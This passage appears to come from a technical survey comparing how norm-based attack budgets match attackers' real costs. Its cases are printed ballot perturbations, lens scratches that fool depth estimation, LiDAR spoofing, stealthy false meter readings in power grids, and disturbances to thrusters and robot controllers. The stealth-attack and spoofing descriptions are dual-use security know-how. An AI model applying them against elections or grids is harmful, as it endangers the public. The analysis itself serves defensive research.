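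They printed and scanned 144,000 examples, up to 96 to a sheet, using six budgets for each attack and 1,000 pictures for each combination. Software then aligned the scans, cut out the ovals and removed some of the printing noise. Accuracy on unaltered ovals that went through the same process was 97% to 99%.

To choose a main budget for each attack, six election-security experts looked at printed examples and picked the level of change they considered undetectable. Kamal and colleagues took the most common answer across all four models. These are the classifiers' accuracies before and after printing, and a lower figure means a more successful attack:

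| | l-infinity, 16/255 | l2, 2 | l1, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 50.0% → 58.3% | 50.0% → 55.2% | 50.0% → 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 94.6% | 50.0% → 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 98.9% | 0% → 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% → 54.0% | 49.8% → 50.3% | 49.9% → 50.1% |

An accuracy near 50% usually means the classifier mistook every blank oval for a filled one but still read the filled ones correctly. At the chosen budgets, two of the three attacks that limit the number of pixels changed cut accuracy on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 to between 50% and 56% before printing. After printing, all three had little effect, and accuracy never fell below 91.9%.

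Before printing, the l2 and l-infinity attacks were the most effective. After printing, the l1 attack gave the lowest accuracy on three of the four models, and the l2 attack gave the lowest on the SVM. The l1 attack's lead is clear only on VGG-16. On CaiT it is two pictures in a thousand, and on ResNet-20 the accuracy of 97.1% is barely below the 97.6% for unaltered ovals.

The budgets also allowed perturbations of very different sizes. A picture has 2,000 pixels and no pixel can change by more than 1, so the inequalities between the norms give these limits:

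| Budget | Largest l1 norm | Largest l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity of 16/255 | 125 | 2.8 |
| l2 of 2 | 89 | 2.0 |
| l1 of 20 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 20 pixels, each by at most 64/255 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| 1 pixel | 1 | 1 |

The l1 attack could therefore have more than twice the l2 norm of the l2 attack, while the l2 attack could use more than four times as much toner. Raising the l2 limit slightly, to 3, reversed the result. Accuracy after printing was then lower than with an l1 limit of 20 on all four models: 50.0% against 60.3% on the SVM, 62.6% against 70.8% on VGG-16, 81.6% against 97.1% on ResNet-20, and 50.0% against 50.1% on CaiT.

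The experts' answers give little reason to prefer either budget. In 24 judgements for each attack, they accepted an l1 budget of 20 in 11 cases and an l2 budget of 3 or more in 10. For CaiT, no expert accepted an l1 budget above 4, and at a budget of 4 accuracy after printing was 74.6%. The l1 attack's apparent advantage in print therefore depends heavily on how the answers for different models were combined.

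A fairer comparison uses two budgets with the same limits on toner and l2 norm. Changing 20 pixels by at most 1 each gives an l1 norm of at most 20, so the l1 attack can make any perturbation the 20-pixel attack can. Before printing, the l1 attack did at least as well on every model. After printing, the 20-pixel attack did better on VGG-16 (59.4% against 70.8%) and much better on ResNet-20 (64.4% against 97.1%), but worse on the SVM and CaiT. One plausible reason is that a laser printer reproduces solid black pixels more reliably than faint grey ones. On a printer like Mahmood and colleagues', a change of 16/255 is only about two dots in a block of 36.

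Kamal and colleagues found no relation between how faithfully an attack's pattern survived printing and how effective the attack was, although they had expected that the best-preserved patterns might also be the most effective. They compared each digital perturbation with its printed and scanned version in three ways. The one-pixel attack had the smallest root-mean-square error and the highest structural similarity, yet it hardly fooled any classifier. The l1 attack came second to last on both measures. By the third measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the l2 attack's pattern was the best preserved.

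These measures mostly record how printing changes the whole picture. Losing the single altered pixel would add an error of only 0.022, but the reported error was 0.054. For the l2 attack, the error of 0.058 corresponds to an l2 distance of about 2.6 over 2,000 pixels, which exceeds the attack's budget of 2. Printing noise of that size rarely misleads the classifiers by itself, since they still classify at least 97% of unaltered ovals correctly. An attack succeeds if enough of the change in the direction that affects the classifier's output survives printing, and an average over all pixels does not measure that part separately.

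The experiment measures whether perturbations of a size that experts judged hard to see survive printing, scanning and noise removal. Kamal and colleagues did not measure toner, money or labour, but the cost of the toner can be estimated. Suppose an ordinary page is 5% black and uses 4 cents of toner. A perturbation with an l1 norm of 20, printed at 200 pixels per inch, would then use about 1/9,000 as much, so altering a million ovals would take about $4 of toner. The largest change the l-infinity budget allows would take about $27.

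The attacker's main expense is gaining control of a ballot printer, and that expense is the same for every perturbation budget. Since blank ovals are meant to be identical, the attacker can reuse one altered image on every ballot, as Mahmood and colleagues point out. Even where the l1 norm correctly ranks perturbations by toner use, it measures almost none of the total cost.

### A scratch on the lens

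The same scratch over a camera lens can change one picture more than another, even though the attacker does no extra work. He et al. engraved scratches by hand on transparent covers in front of a camera. When light from a bright, compact source such as a headlight reaches a scratch, some of it spreads into a long streak across the picture. Software that estimates distance from the picture may then place a nearby vehicle too close or too far away. In outdoor tests, the estimates shifted by about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night.

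The same cover has almost no effect without a suitable light. When the test car approached at night with its lights off, the average estimates of two models changed by 0.1% and 1.6%. A scratch can therefore cause a large perturbation in one frame and almost none in another, although the attacker made it only once. The light in the streak comes from the other car's headlights or from reflected sunlight, so the streak's l1 norm measures energy that the attacker does not supply.

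He and colleagues also simulated one to four scratches on recorded driving scenes and reported how much the pictures changed, as a peak signal-to-noise ratio. The squared l2 norm follows approximately from that ratio. Here it is scaled so that one scratch by day equals 1, for scratches designed to make vehicles look closer:

| Scratches | Squared l2, day | Squared l2, night | Distance shift, day | Distance shift, night |
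|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.9 | −15% | −23% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 5.9 | −20% | −29% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 8.0 | −23% | −36% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 11.0 | −26% | −40% |

Under fixed lighting, the squared l2 norm grows nearly in proportion to the number of scratches, so it is a fair guide to the time spent cutting them. It is not a fair guide when the lighting varies, because one scratch at night changes the picture more than three do by day.

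Cutting time is also a small part of the effort. The attacker needs unattended access to the camera, but can make one scratch or four in a single visit. The design of the scratches matters far more than their number. For one distance-estimating model at night, two randomly placed scratches made vehicles look 3% closer on average, while two optimised ones made them look 32% closer. Both pairs take the same amount of cutting, but the optimised pair came from a computer search that tried 100 designs for each driving sequence. The cutting doesn't have to be very exact, since the simulated attack kept at least 76% of its effect when the angles were off by 5 degrees.

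The cost depends more on how many vehicles an attacker wants to mislead. A sticker on a road sign can affect every car that passes, but a scratch on a camera lens affects only the car that carries it. To mislead ten cars with scratches, an attacker needs access to ten cameras, but a norm calculated from one camera's pictures is the same whether the attacker has scratched one lens or ten.

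## False points and false meter readings

Once an attacker has broken into an electricity meter, adding 100 megawatts to its reading is as easy as adding 1. The l0 distance, which counts the changed readings and ignores the size of each change, therefore measures an attacker's effort well on electricity grids. Researchers also count false points when they limit what an attacker can do to the laser scanners on self-driving cars, but there the count is a rougher guide to effort.

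### Budgets counted in points

A LiDAR sensor fires short infrared pulses in thousands of directions and times the echoes. The light travels out and back, so an echo that arrives after t seconds comes from a distance of r = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. Each echo becomes a point, and a car's software looks for vehicles and people in the resulting cloud of points. An attacker who sends a laser pulse into the sensor at the right moment can create a point where there is no object.

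Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false points an attacker could create on a 16-laser sensor. They created about 100, up from 10 in earlier work, but only about 60 near the centre of the beam appeared reliably. They therefore modelled attackers with 20, 40 or 60 points, using the lower figures for a slower laser or cruder optics. This limit comes from measuring the attacker's equipment, unlike the norm limits in image research.

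The number of false points is a poor guide to their effect. Carefully placed points made the Apollo driving software detect an obstacle about 5 metres ahead in roughly 75% of attempts, while none of 100 random patterns of 160 points did.

Later equipment quickly raised the limit. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) reached 200 reliable points with a better lens and more accurate timing. A real vehicle at close range returns about 2,000. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) lists later systems that injected 4,200 points by laser and 16,000 by electromagnetic interference. The effort needed per point probably differs between such different devices.

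Zhang and colleagues use budgets of 100–200, 300–500 and 500–1,000 points in their own benchmark. Even the largest is less than a quarter of what the 4,200-point system achieved, so equipment can now exceed all of these budgets.

### Moving a point further costs no more

Suppose each coordinate is one direction of the scan, and $\delta_i$ is the change in the distance measured there. The attacker sets that distance by delaying a pulse, and each extra nanosecond adds 15 centimetres. Moving 60 points by 1 metre each gives an l2 norm of 7.7, and moving them by 10 metres gives 77. If the sensor receives from one direction at a time, both changes take 60 pulses of the same strength, so the attacker uses the same energy even though the l2 norm is ten times larger.

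With distances in metres, the spread perturbation moves 256 points by 10 centimetres each, and the concentrated one moves a single point by 1.6 metres. The delays are 0.7 and 10.7 nanoseconds respectively, but the attacker needs 256 pulses for the first and one for the second, so their physical costs are 256 units and 1 unit.

Some sensors vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker can't predict when a pulse will leave and therefore can't choose the distance at which a false point appears, however much power is available. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine sensor models, and five of the six newer ones do this.

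Timing can also make the same number of points more effective. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) attacks software that works out a vehicle's position by matching successive scans. It coordinates changes in the injected pattern over time and succeeds much more often than earlier methods in cities and indoors. A budget of points per scan doesn't distinguish a changing pattern from a fixed one with the same number of points.

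### Where the point count fails

The number of pulses is a better measure of an attack's energy than the number of false points, because one pulse can create several neighbouring points. Yoshida, Sato and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* that an attacker's beam spreads wider than the sensor, so one pulse reaches every receiver that is listening at that moment. The nine sensors in Guesmi and Shafique's comparison fire between 1 and 32 lasers at once. On a sensor that fires 32, an attacker might create 256 points with 8 pulses, although the 32 points from each pulse would all appear at the same distance.

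The sensor detects a peak in the light it receives from each direction, and under attack it generally picks one of the attacker's pulses because they are stronger than the real echo. Each pulse therefore also has to be strong enough for the sensor to pick it, but extra power above that threshold does not move the point any further. If the threshold were the same in every direction and the beam were uniform, energy would be proportional to the number of pulses. Real beams are weaker towards the edge, which is why about 40 of Cao and colleagues' 100 points were unreliable.

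The equipment is a fixed expense, so someone who owns a device that can create 60 points saves almost nothing by creating only 20. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) puts the price of a laser device for attacking LiDAR at more than $1,000.

A jammer floods the sensor with rapid pulses that make the measured distances random. It does not choose individual points, so the number of altered points depends mostly on the sensor. At a million pulses a second, a rate Yoshida and colleagues give as an example, a jammer uses about 5,600 pulses per turn to cover a 20-degree sector of a sensor that turns ten times a second. A sensor with 64 lasers and steps of 0.136 degrees measures about 9,400 directions in that sector, while one with 16 lasers and steps of 0.2 degrees measures 1,600. The l0 distance could therefore differ by a factor of six for the same emission.

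Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by using sector width to describe attacks that remove points. The sectors are 10 to 60 degrees wide, and the attack removes 90% to 100% of the points inside. At a fixed pulse rate and power, the energy the attacker uses is proportional to the sector's width.

### A false reading that raises no alarm

Electricity meters are a better match for the l0 distance because they are separate devices, often many kilometres apart. A grid's control centre uses their readings to estimate the state of the network, mainly the phase angle of the voltage at each bus (a point where lines meet). In the usual linear approximation, the readings z and the unknown angles x satisfy

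$$z = Hx + e,$$

where the matrix H describes the network and e is the meters' error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the software finds the estimate $\hat x$ that fits the readings best. It raises an alarm if the leftover disagreement, $\|z-H\hat x\|_2$, exceeds a threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can avoid the alarm. The attacker picks a false shift c in the angles and changes the readings by δ = Hc. The estimate moves to $\hat x + c$, and the disagreement becomes

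$$z+\delta-H(\hat x+c) = z-H\hat x .$$

The alarm uses the l2 norm of the residual, the difference between the meter readings and the values the linear model estimates for them. If the false readings agree with one another under that model, the attack leaves the residual unchanged, however large the perturbation δ is. The l2 norm of δ therefore does not determine whether the alarm goes off.

Liu and colleagues describe an attacker who can compromise at most k meters, which is a limit on the l0 norm. In a simulated network of 300 buses and 1,122 meters, compromising ten meters was usually enough to shift one chosen angle by a chosen amount. When they picked 30% of the meters at random, an attack that avoided the alarm was possible in only about 60% of trials, even with no particular target. Choosing the right meters requires knowing H, which power companies usually keep secret. The attacker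 has to obtain H only once, and the effort does not depend on the number of meters compromised.

### The fewest meters

Sandberg, Teixeira and Johansson (2010), in *On Security Indices for State Estimators in Power Networks*, turned the count into a measure of how well each meter is protected. The security index of meter k is the smallest number of meters, including k itself, that an attacker must alter together to falsify its reading without increasing the risk of an alarm:

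$$\alpha_k = \min_c \|Hc\|_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (Hc)_k = 1 .$$

The 1 only sets the scale, because multiplying the solution by 30 makes the false reading 30 times larger but doesn't change the number of meters.

For example, suppose a power station feeds two lines. Meter 1 reads the station's total output, and meters 2 and 3 read the power arriving at the far ends of the lines. Ignoring losses, the first reading should equal the sum of the other two. With the two line flows as the unknowns,

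$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

An attacker wants meter 1 to read 30 megawatts too high. Changing it alone creates a disagreement, so the attacker must also add a total of 30 megawatts to the other two readings:

| Change to meters 1, 2 and 3 (MW) | Meters altered | l1 | l2 | Disagreement (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | 1 | 30 | 30 | 17.3 |
| 30, 30, 0 | 2 | 60 | 42.4 | 0 |
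| 30, 15, 15 | 3 | 60 | 36.7 | 0 |

The security index of meter 1 is 2. Among changes that cause no disagreement, the one with the smallest l2 norm alters all three meters, because 15² + 15² is less than 30². An attacker who minimised the l2 norm would have to visit three sites instead of two.

Sandberg and colleagues give a formula for the smallest-l2 change that falsifies reading k by one unit. It is column k of $K = H(H^TH)^{-1}H^T$ divided by the entry $K_{kk}$. In the three-meter example, the first column is (2/3, 1/3, 1/3), so the change is (1, 1/2, 1/2). They note that such changes generally involve many meters. In their own five-meter example, the smallest-l2 way to falsify one reading alters four meters, while the smallest-l0 way alters two.

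Larger changes can still be riskier for the attacker. Real power flows are not exactly linear, so a very large false reading may set off the alarm even if it fits the linear model. The attacker may accept the extra work of visiting another site to reduce this risk of detection.

An attacker willing to trigger an alarm may need to alter fewer meters than the index suggests. *Jamming aided Generalized Data Attacks* (2015) describes attacks that cause the software to discard honest readings as errors. In Sandberg and colleagues' example, one meter has an index of 3, so altering it undetected requires false readings from three meters in total. If the attacker alters only two of the three, the software can remove the disagreement by discarding the one honest reading instead of the two false ones.

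### Why the search is hard, and when l1 helps

Any change to a meter's reading adds 1 to the l0 distance, regardless of the size of the change. Small adjustments to an attack therefore don't show which meters it could leave unchanged, and a direct search has to try one set of meters after another. There are about 8 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 meters from 1,122.

Hendrickx, Johansson and colleagues (2012) proved in *Efficient Computations of a Security Index for False Data Attacks* that computing the index is NP-hard even for matrices that describe power networks. This hardness does little to protect a grid, because an attacker does not need the exact minimum. Liu and colleagues' quick search took about 17 seconds on an ordinary PC to find an attack on the 300-bus network that used at most 12 meters.

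Minimising the l1 norm $\|Hc\|_1$ instead of the count, under the same condition, is a linear program, which computers can solve much more efficiently. The solutions often leave many readings unchanged. The l1 norm is only a computational aid here, whereas it measures the energy of light reaching a camera.

*On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) proves that minimizing the number of falsified meters and minimizing the l1 norm of the false readings have a common solution when the measurement matrix is totally unimodular (every square submatrix has a determinant of −1, 0 or 1). Networks that measure only line flows meet this condition once the flows are rescaled to phase-angle differences. The rescaling changes the l1 norm but not the number of falsified meters.

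The solution must also be a corner of the set of allowed solutions. The three-meter matrix is totally unimodular, but every change of the form (30, 30t, 30 − 30t) with t between 0 and 1 has the smallest possible l1 norm, 60. The corners, t = 0 and t = 1, each alter two meters, while a solver that stopped at t = 1/2 would return the three-meter attack, (30, 15, 15). Sou and colleagues recommend the simplex method, which always ends at a corner.

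For other matrices, minimising the l1 norm can miss the attack that changes the fewest meters. Suppose an attacker can hide an error of 1 in one meter's reading either by changing one other meter by 5 or by changing two others by 1 each. The first attack changes two meters and has an l1 norm of 6, while the second changes three and has an l1 norm of 3, so minimising l1 gives the second.

### Meters with different prices

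Some meters are harder to reach than others. If altering meter i costs $w_i$, the attacker pays

$$C(\delta) = \sum_{i:\,\delta_i\neq 0} w_i .$$

This is a weighted count. In the three-meter example, suppose meter 2 is harder to tamper with because it is in a guarded building, so it has a weight of 10, while the others have a weight of 1 each. Altering meter 2 to hide the false reading gives a total weight of 11, while altering meter 3 instead gives 2, although both attacks alter two meters. Sou and colleagues treat some meters as fully protected, for instance by encryption, which amounts to giving them infinite weight.

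Hendrickx and colleagues assign separate weights to altering the meters on each line and at each bus. They can efficiently find the attack with the lowest total weight if altering a bus's meter never has a greater weight than altering the meters on any line connected to it. That attack divides the buses into two groups and shifts every phase angle in one group by the same amount. Flows change only on lines that join the groups, so the attacker has to alter only the meters on those lines and at the buses at their ends. Finding the division with the lowest total weight is a version of the minimum-cut problem, which has fast exact solutions. The same method works when every line has a meter at both ends and every bus has one, all with equal weights.

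At one unit per altered meter, the spread perturbation again requires 256 units and the concentrated one requires 1. Avoiding the alarm can require altering more meters. If the altered meter has a security index of 3, for example, the attacker must alter two others.

The effort an attack takes also depends on which meters share a building or a communication link. If the 256 meters were in 16 substations and one break-in gave access to every meter in a substation, the spread perturbation would take 16 break-ins. Similarly, one sticker can change many neighbouring pixels at once. *Network-layer Protection Schemes against Stealth Attacks on State Estimators in Power Systems*, by Vuković, Sou and colleagues, includes the network that carries readings from the substations in its analysis. An attacker who controls one of that network's links could alter every unprotected reading that passes through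 it.

Sandberg and colleagues also consider an attacker who breaks into the control centre's computers. One intrusion there could give access to all the readings, and a perturbation spread across many readings would then take the same effort as one concentrated in a few.

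## Disturbances to motors and thrusters

An attacker can also disturb a machine's movement by pushing on it or falsifying the commands to its motors. A single push may heat a motor, use up propellant, require a strong enough device and keep that device switched on. Each of these demands on the attacker depends on a different norm of the same list of forces. Control engineers have compared these demands since at least the 1960s because their own machines face them too.

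### Four costs of one force

Let each coordinate be the force during one short time step of length Δt. An electric motor's torque τ is proportional to its current I, so τ = kI. The current heats a winding of resistance R with a power of I²R, so the total heat is

$$Q = \frac{R\,\Delta t}{k^2}\sum_i \tau_i^2 .$$

The energy an electric motor loses as heat in its windings when it produces a disturbance torque is proportional to the squared l2 norm of that torque over time, just as the energy of a radio signal is proportional to the signal's squared l2 norm. If the motor pushes through a fixed lever or gear, force is proportional to torque, so the heat is also proportional to the squared l2 norm of the force.

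A thruster pushes by expelling gas. Its force equals the exhaust speed $v_e$ multiplied by the mass of gas leaving per second, so the propellant used is

$$M = \frac{\Delta t}{v_e}\sum_i |F_i| .$$

A thruster uses gas whichever direction it pushes, so the l1 norm, which sums the absolute values of the forces, measures gas use. The thruster must also be strong enough to produce the largest force, which is the l-infinity norm. It is switched on for Δt times the l0 distance, the number of time steps with nonzero force.

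*Maximum Hands-Off Control* (Nagahara, Quevedo and Nešić, 2014) matches three of these costs to the same norms. Engineers minimise the l2 norm of a command to prevent overheating, the l1 norm to save fuel, and the l0 distance to keep a device off for as long as possible, as when a car stops its engine at a red light.

This example treats the two standard perturbations as forces in newtons, with time steps of 10 milliseconds. It assumes that the motor needs 1 ampere per newton and has a winding resistance of 1 ohm, and that the thruster's exhaust leaves at 700 metres per second, roughly the speed for cold nitrogen.

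| | Spread perturbation | Concentrated perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in the winding (squared l2) | 26 mJ | 26 mJ |
| Propellant (l1) | 0.37 g | 0.023 g |
| Peak force (l-infinity) | 0.1 N | 1.6 N |
| Time switched on (l0) | 2.56 s | 0.01 s |

The two perturbations would produce the same amount of heat in a motor, but the spread one would use 16 times as much gas in a thruster. An ideal fan in still air needs power proportional to its thrust raised to the power 1.5, so the spread perturbation would take four times as much energy as the other.

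### Mechanical work

The mechanical work a force does is the force multiplied by the velocity of the object it pushes, added up over time. No norm of the force can equal this work, because work also depends on how the machine is moving and can be negative.

If nothing else acts on a mass m moving at speed $v_0$, a push along its line of motion does work of

$$W = v_0 J + \frac{J^2}{2m}, \qquad J = \Delta t\sum_i F_i .$$

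For example, a force of 1 newton for half a second does 1.125 joules of work on a 1-kilogram cart if the cart is rolling at 2 metres per second in the same direction. If the cart is rolling at the same speed in the opposite direction, the work is −0.875 joules, because the push takes energy out of the cart. The four measures of the force are the same in both cases. The term $v_0J$ resembles the cross term for a radio transmitter that alters its own signal, which can also be negative.

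*How Many Impulses Redux* (2019), a study of spacecraft trajectories, notes that thrust changes kinetic energy the most when it points along or against the velocity. The signs of the forces matter even when a mass starts at rest. On a 1-kilogram mass at rest, the spread perturbation does 33 millijoules of work if all its forces point the same way and no net work if they alternate. The concentrated perturbation does 0.13 millijoules.

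Work is also a poor measure of the energy or gas an attack uses. A motor pressing against a wall does no work, but its winding still heats up. The electrical energy a motor draws is roughly the winding heat plus the work, so the squared l2 norm is a good guide when the motor pushes hard and moves slowly. When the work is negative, some motors can return part of the energy to the battery, but a thruster cannot recover its gas.

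### Moving a mass from rest to rest

The choice of cost changes which disturbance is cheapest. Suppose an attacker wants to shift a free-floating 1-kilogram machine by 1 metre in 1 second and leave it with no extra speed, and the machine does not correct its course. Writing the force as f(t), the two requirements are

$$\int_0^1 f(t)\,dt = 0, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-t)\,f(t)\,dt = 1 .$$

The first requirement cancels the extra speed and the second fixes the distance. The force that meets both with the smallest l2 norm is a straight line in t, because any part of f perpendicular to the functions 1 and t adds to the norm without helping to meet either requirement. Solving for the line gives f(t) = 6(1 − 2t), which falls from 6 newtons to −6. This is the minimum-energy command, where "energy" means the squared l2 norm.

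Saving propellant requires a force with a different shape. A force that speeds the machine up and then slows it down uses propellant in proportion to twice the top speed. Because the average speed has to be 1 metre per second, the machine uses the least propellant if it reaches cruising speed quickly, coasts, and brakes at the end. Athans (1963), in *Minimum-Fuel Feedback Control Systems*, proved that when thrust has an upper limit, the minimum-fuel command is always full thrust, no thrust or full reverse. With a limit of F newtons and burns of $t_1$ seconds at each end, the distance requirement becomes $F t_1(1-t_1) = 1$.

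| Command | Squared l2 (N²·s) | l1 (N·s) | Peak (N) | Time on (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum energy | 12.0 | 3.00 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Minimum fuel, limit of 6 N | 15.2 | 2.54 | 6 | 0.42 |
| Minimum fuel, limit of 24 N | 50.2 | 2.09 | 24 | 0.09 |
| Minimum peak | 16.0 | 4.00 | 4 | 1.00 |

With the same peak force, the minimum-energy command uses 18% more propellant than the minimum-fuel command, while the minimum-fuel command would produce 27% more heat in a motor. Both gaps widen as the thrust limit rises. The propellant used by the minimum-fuel command approaches 2, so the minimum-energy command uses up to 50% more, and the heat from the minimum-fuel command grows without bound.

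The command in the last row is full thrust for half the time and full reverse for the other half. *How Many Impulses Redux* explains why this command has the smallest peak. The weakest thruster that can finish in a given time has to fire at full thrust throughout, so its command is also the fastest possible for that thruster. This command uses twice as much propellant as the theoretical minimum.

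All four commands do zero net work, because the machine starts and ends at rest. Speeding it up takes 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 2.0 joules of work respectively. These values put the commands in the same order as propellant use does, but the proportions differ.

Torres (2014) compared two controllers that turn a vehicle to a new orientation, one balancing time against fuel and the other balancing time against energy. Which controller was more efficient depended on the cost function that described the actuator.

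### Fuel costs in spaceflight

Propellant matters most in space, where a vehicle has to carry all it will use. Ross writes in *Space Trajectory Optimization and L1-Optimal Control Problems* that the amount required mainly determines whether a mission is feasible. Ross, Gong and Sekhavat (2007) write in *Low-Thrust, High-Accuracy Trajectory Optimization* that fuel in space is so expensive because space operations are difficult, and that its chemical composition has little to do with the expense.

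Many spacecraft controllers nevertheless minimise a quadratic objective (a sum of squares). *Geometric Conditions for Lossless Convexification in Linear Optimal Control with Discrete-Valued Inputs* (Arenas-Uribe, Poonawala and Hoagg, 2025) uses the l1 norm instead, citing Ross's work to explain that a quadratic objective does not minimise fuel directly and so shortens missions.

Leomanni, Bianchini and colleagues explain in *Sum-of-Norms Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Maneuvering* that the right fuel norm also depends on how the thrusters are mounted. With separate thrusters along each axis, fuel use is the sum of the absolute forces across all axes and over time. With one thruster that the spacecraft turns to point in any direction, fuel use is the l2 norm of the force components at each moment, summed over time, which makes it an l1 norm across time. A force with components of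 3 newtons along one axis and 4 along another uses 7 units of fuel with separate thrusters and 5 with a steerable one.

Leomanni and colleagues simulated a spacecraft approaching another orbiting body from 110 kilometres away. With a steerable thruster, a controller that minimised a quadratic objective used 93.1 units of fuel, and one that minimised the matching sum of norms used 87.2. With separate thrusters, the figures were 114 and 105.3. The quadratic controllers used about 7% and 8% more fuel, respectively, even though they took longer to settle at the target. The waste was smaller than in the rest-to-rest example, as expected, because the controllers also had to trade fuel against tracking error.

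### When fuel and time switched on agree

In the rest-to-rest example, the minimum-fuel command also keeps the thruster on for the shortest time. Nagahara and colleagues proved that this holds quite generally. If the thrust limit is scaled to 1, a command's l1 norm can't exceed its time switched on, because the magnitude of the force is at most 1 at every moment. The two are equal if the force is always 1, 0 or −1. Under a condition called normality, every minimum-fuel command has this form, so it also has the shortest possible on-time.

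The proof requires a thrust limit because without one, an attacker could always shorten the burns by increasing the thrust, and no shortest on-time would exist. In the table, raising the limit from 6 to 24 newtons cuts the shortest on-time from 0.42 to 0.09 seconds.

It also needs normality. *Maximum Hands-off Control without Normality Assumption* (2015) gives an example of a minimum-fuel command that does not minimise on-time. In a simple case, a cart's speed equals the command, and the attacker has to move it 1 metre in 2 seconds with a speed limit of 1 metre per second. The attacker can run it at half speed throughout or at full speed for 1 second. Both commands have an l1 norm of 1, but the first keeps the motor on for twice as long.

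When thrusters can only be fully on or off, the l1 norm and the squared l2 norm both rank disturbances by total on-time. The thrust is always F or zero, so the l1 norm is F times the on-time and the squared l2 norm is F² times the on-time. Arenas-Uribe and colleagues simulated such thrusters on a small spacecraft that had to meet another one about 500 metres away in 192 seconds. Its fuel use, measured as total speed change, was 19.4 metres per second. Each thruster gives an acceleration of 0.05 metres per second squared, so the total firing time, added up over the three axes, was about 388 seconds.

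The norms don't measure how often a thruster switches on and off. Ten 1-second pulses wear a valve more than one 10-second pulse at the same thrust, but the norms are the same for both.

### Falsifying a controller's commands

An attacker who changes a machine's commands does not supply the energy for the resulting force. *ASGARD* (2026), a study of defences for drones, mentions software exploits that alter stored data such as a drone's commands. In such an attack, the drone's battery supplies the power and its motor windings heat up. The attacker's effort goes into the break-in, and a larger false command takes no more effort than a smaller one, as with a falsified meter reading.

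The machine's hardware still limits the perturbation. *Path Invariance of a Quadrotor System under Cyber Attacks with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) simulates an attack on one rotor of a 1.1-kilogram drone whose propellers can each produce at least 8 newtons. Hovering takes about 2.7 newtons per rotor, so a false command could lower the thrust by up to 2.7 newtons or raise it by 5.3 or more. The l-infinity norm describes this peak limit only roughly, because it bounds increases and decreases equally. In the simulation, the attack stayed within a bound and the controller kept the drone on its path.

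*Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Ghadai and colleagues, 2019) studies attacks on controllers trained by trial and error in simulation. In one test, the controller lands a small spacecraft using one command for vertical thrust and one for sideways thrust. The attacker adds a perturbation to both commands at every time step, with a limit on the perturbation's l1 or l2 norm.

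The experiments compared two ways of distributing the budget over time. A short-sighted attacker gets an equal share at every step and does as much immediate harm as possible. A planning attacker simulates the next 5 or 10 steps and can save its budget for the moments when it does the most damage. With a total budget of 3 over 5 steps, only the planning attacker clearly lowered the lander's score. With a budget of 5, both did, but the planning attacker did much more harm. Spreading the same budget over 10 steps generally weakened the attacks.

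The comparison holds the sum of the step sizes equal, which is closer to limiting fuel than to limiting heat. An attacker who puts everything into one of five steps has the same sum as one who spreads it evenly, but five times the sum of squares. A limit on heat might therefore remove some of the planning attacker's advantage.

Lee and colleagues mention in a footnote that the budget could represent the energy needed to influence an actuator or how hard the attack is to notice, but they do not define it as either. The commands are also a poor measure of force. In the public version of the simulation, the main engine stays off for any command below 0 and starts at half power above it. Changing a command from −0.1 to 0.1 therefore turns the engine on at just over half power, while the larger change from −0.9 to −0.1 has no effect on thrust.

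Burning extra fuel can be part of the damage from an attack. In one run, the attacked lander touched down, rose again and hovered until the test ended. The fuel it burned while hovering lowered its score. In this case, a limit on propellant would restrict the victim's loss, which the attacker would want to maximize.

### Pushing and jamming robots

An attacker who pushes a robot from outside does use energy or fuel to produce the force, but researchers who train robots against such pushes seldom specify a device that produces them. In *Robust Deterministic Policy Gradient for Disturbance Attenuation* (2025), a simulated adversary pushes a drone along three axes and incurs a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared forces. This penalty would match the heat in a motor that pushed the drone through a fixed linkage, but it would overstate the energy or fuel that a fan or thruster uses for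 strong pushes relative to weak ones.

If larger perturbations carry no penalty, an adversary can use the largest ones allowed. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) lets an adversary change the simulated aircraft's properties within fixed limits, and the adversary tended to stay at those limits. For a baseline controller, the largest deviation from the flight path averaged 12.1 metres under these changes and 9.9 metres under random ones. For a controller trained against the adversary, the averages were 8.0 and 6.5 metres. The limits are a peak budget for each property. They describe how wrong the designer's model of the aircraft might be, so they do not measure the resources an attacker would need.

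*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) applies a constant force to a walking robot and measures how long it takes to fall. The adversarially trained controller responded more evenly to pushes from different directions. Such a test gives all four measures, because a constant force F lasting t seconds has a squared l2 norm of F²t, an l1 norm of Ft, a peak of F and an on-time of t. Suppose a robot falls after 1 second at 100 newtons and after 3 seconds at 50. The weaker push would take 50% more propellant from a thruster but produce 25% less heat in a motor.

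Jamming has the attack budget that most closely matches what the attacker physically expends, even though it exerts no force. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) simulates jamming that interrupts a drone's control until the drone tilts too far or strays too far from its position. It measures the attack by the seconds of jamming needed per failure, which is an l0 distance in time. A jammer that transmits at constant power uses energy in proportion to that time.

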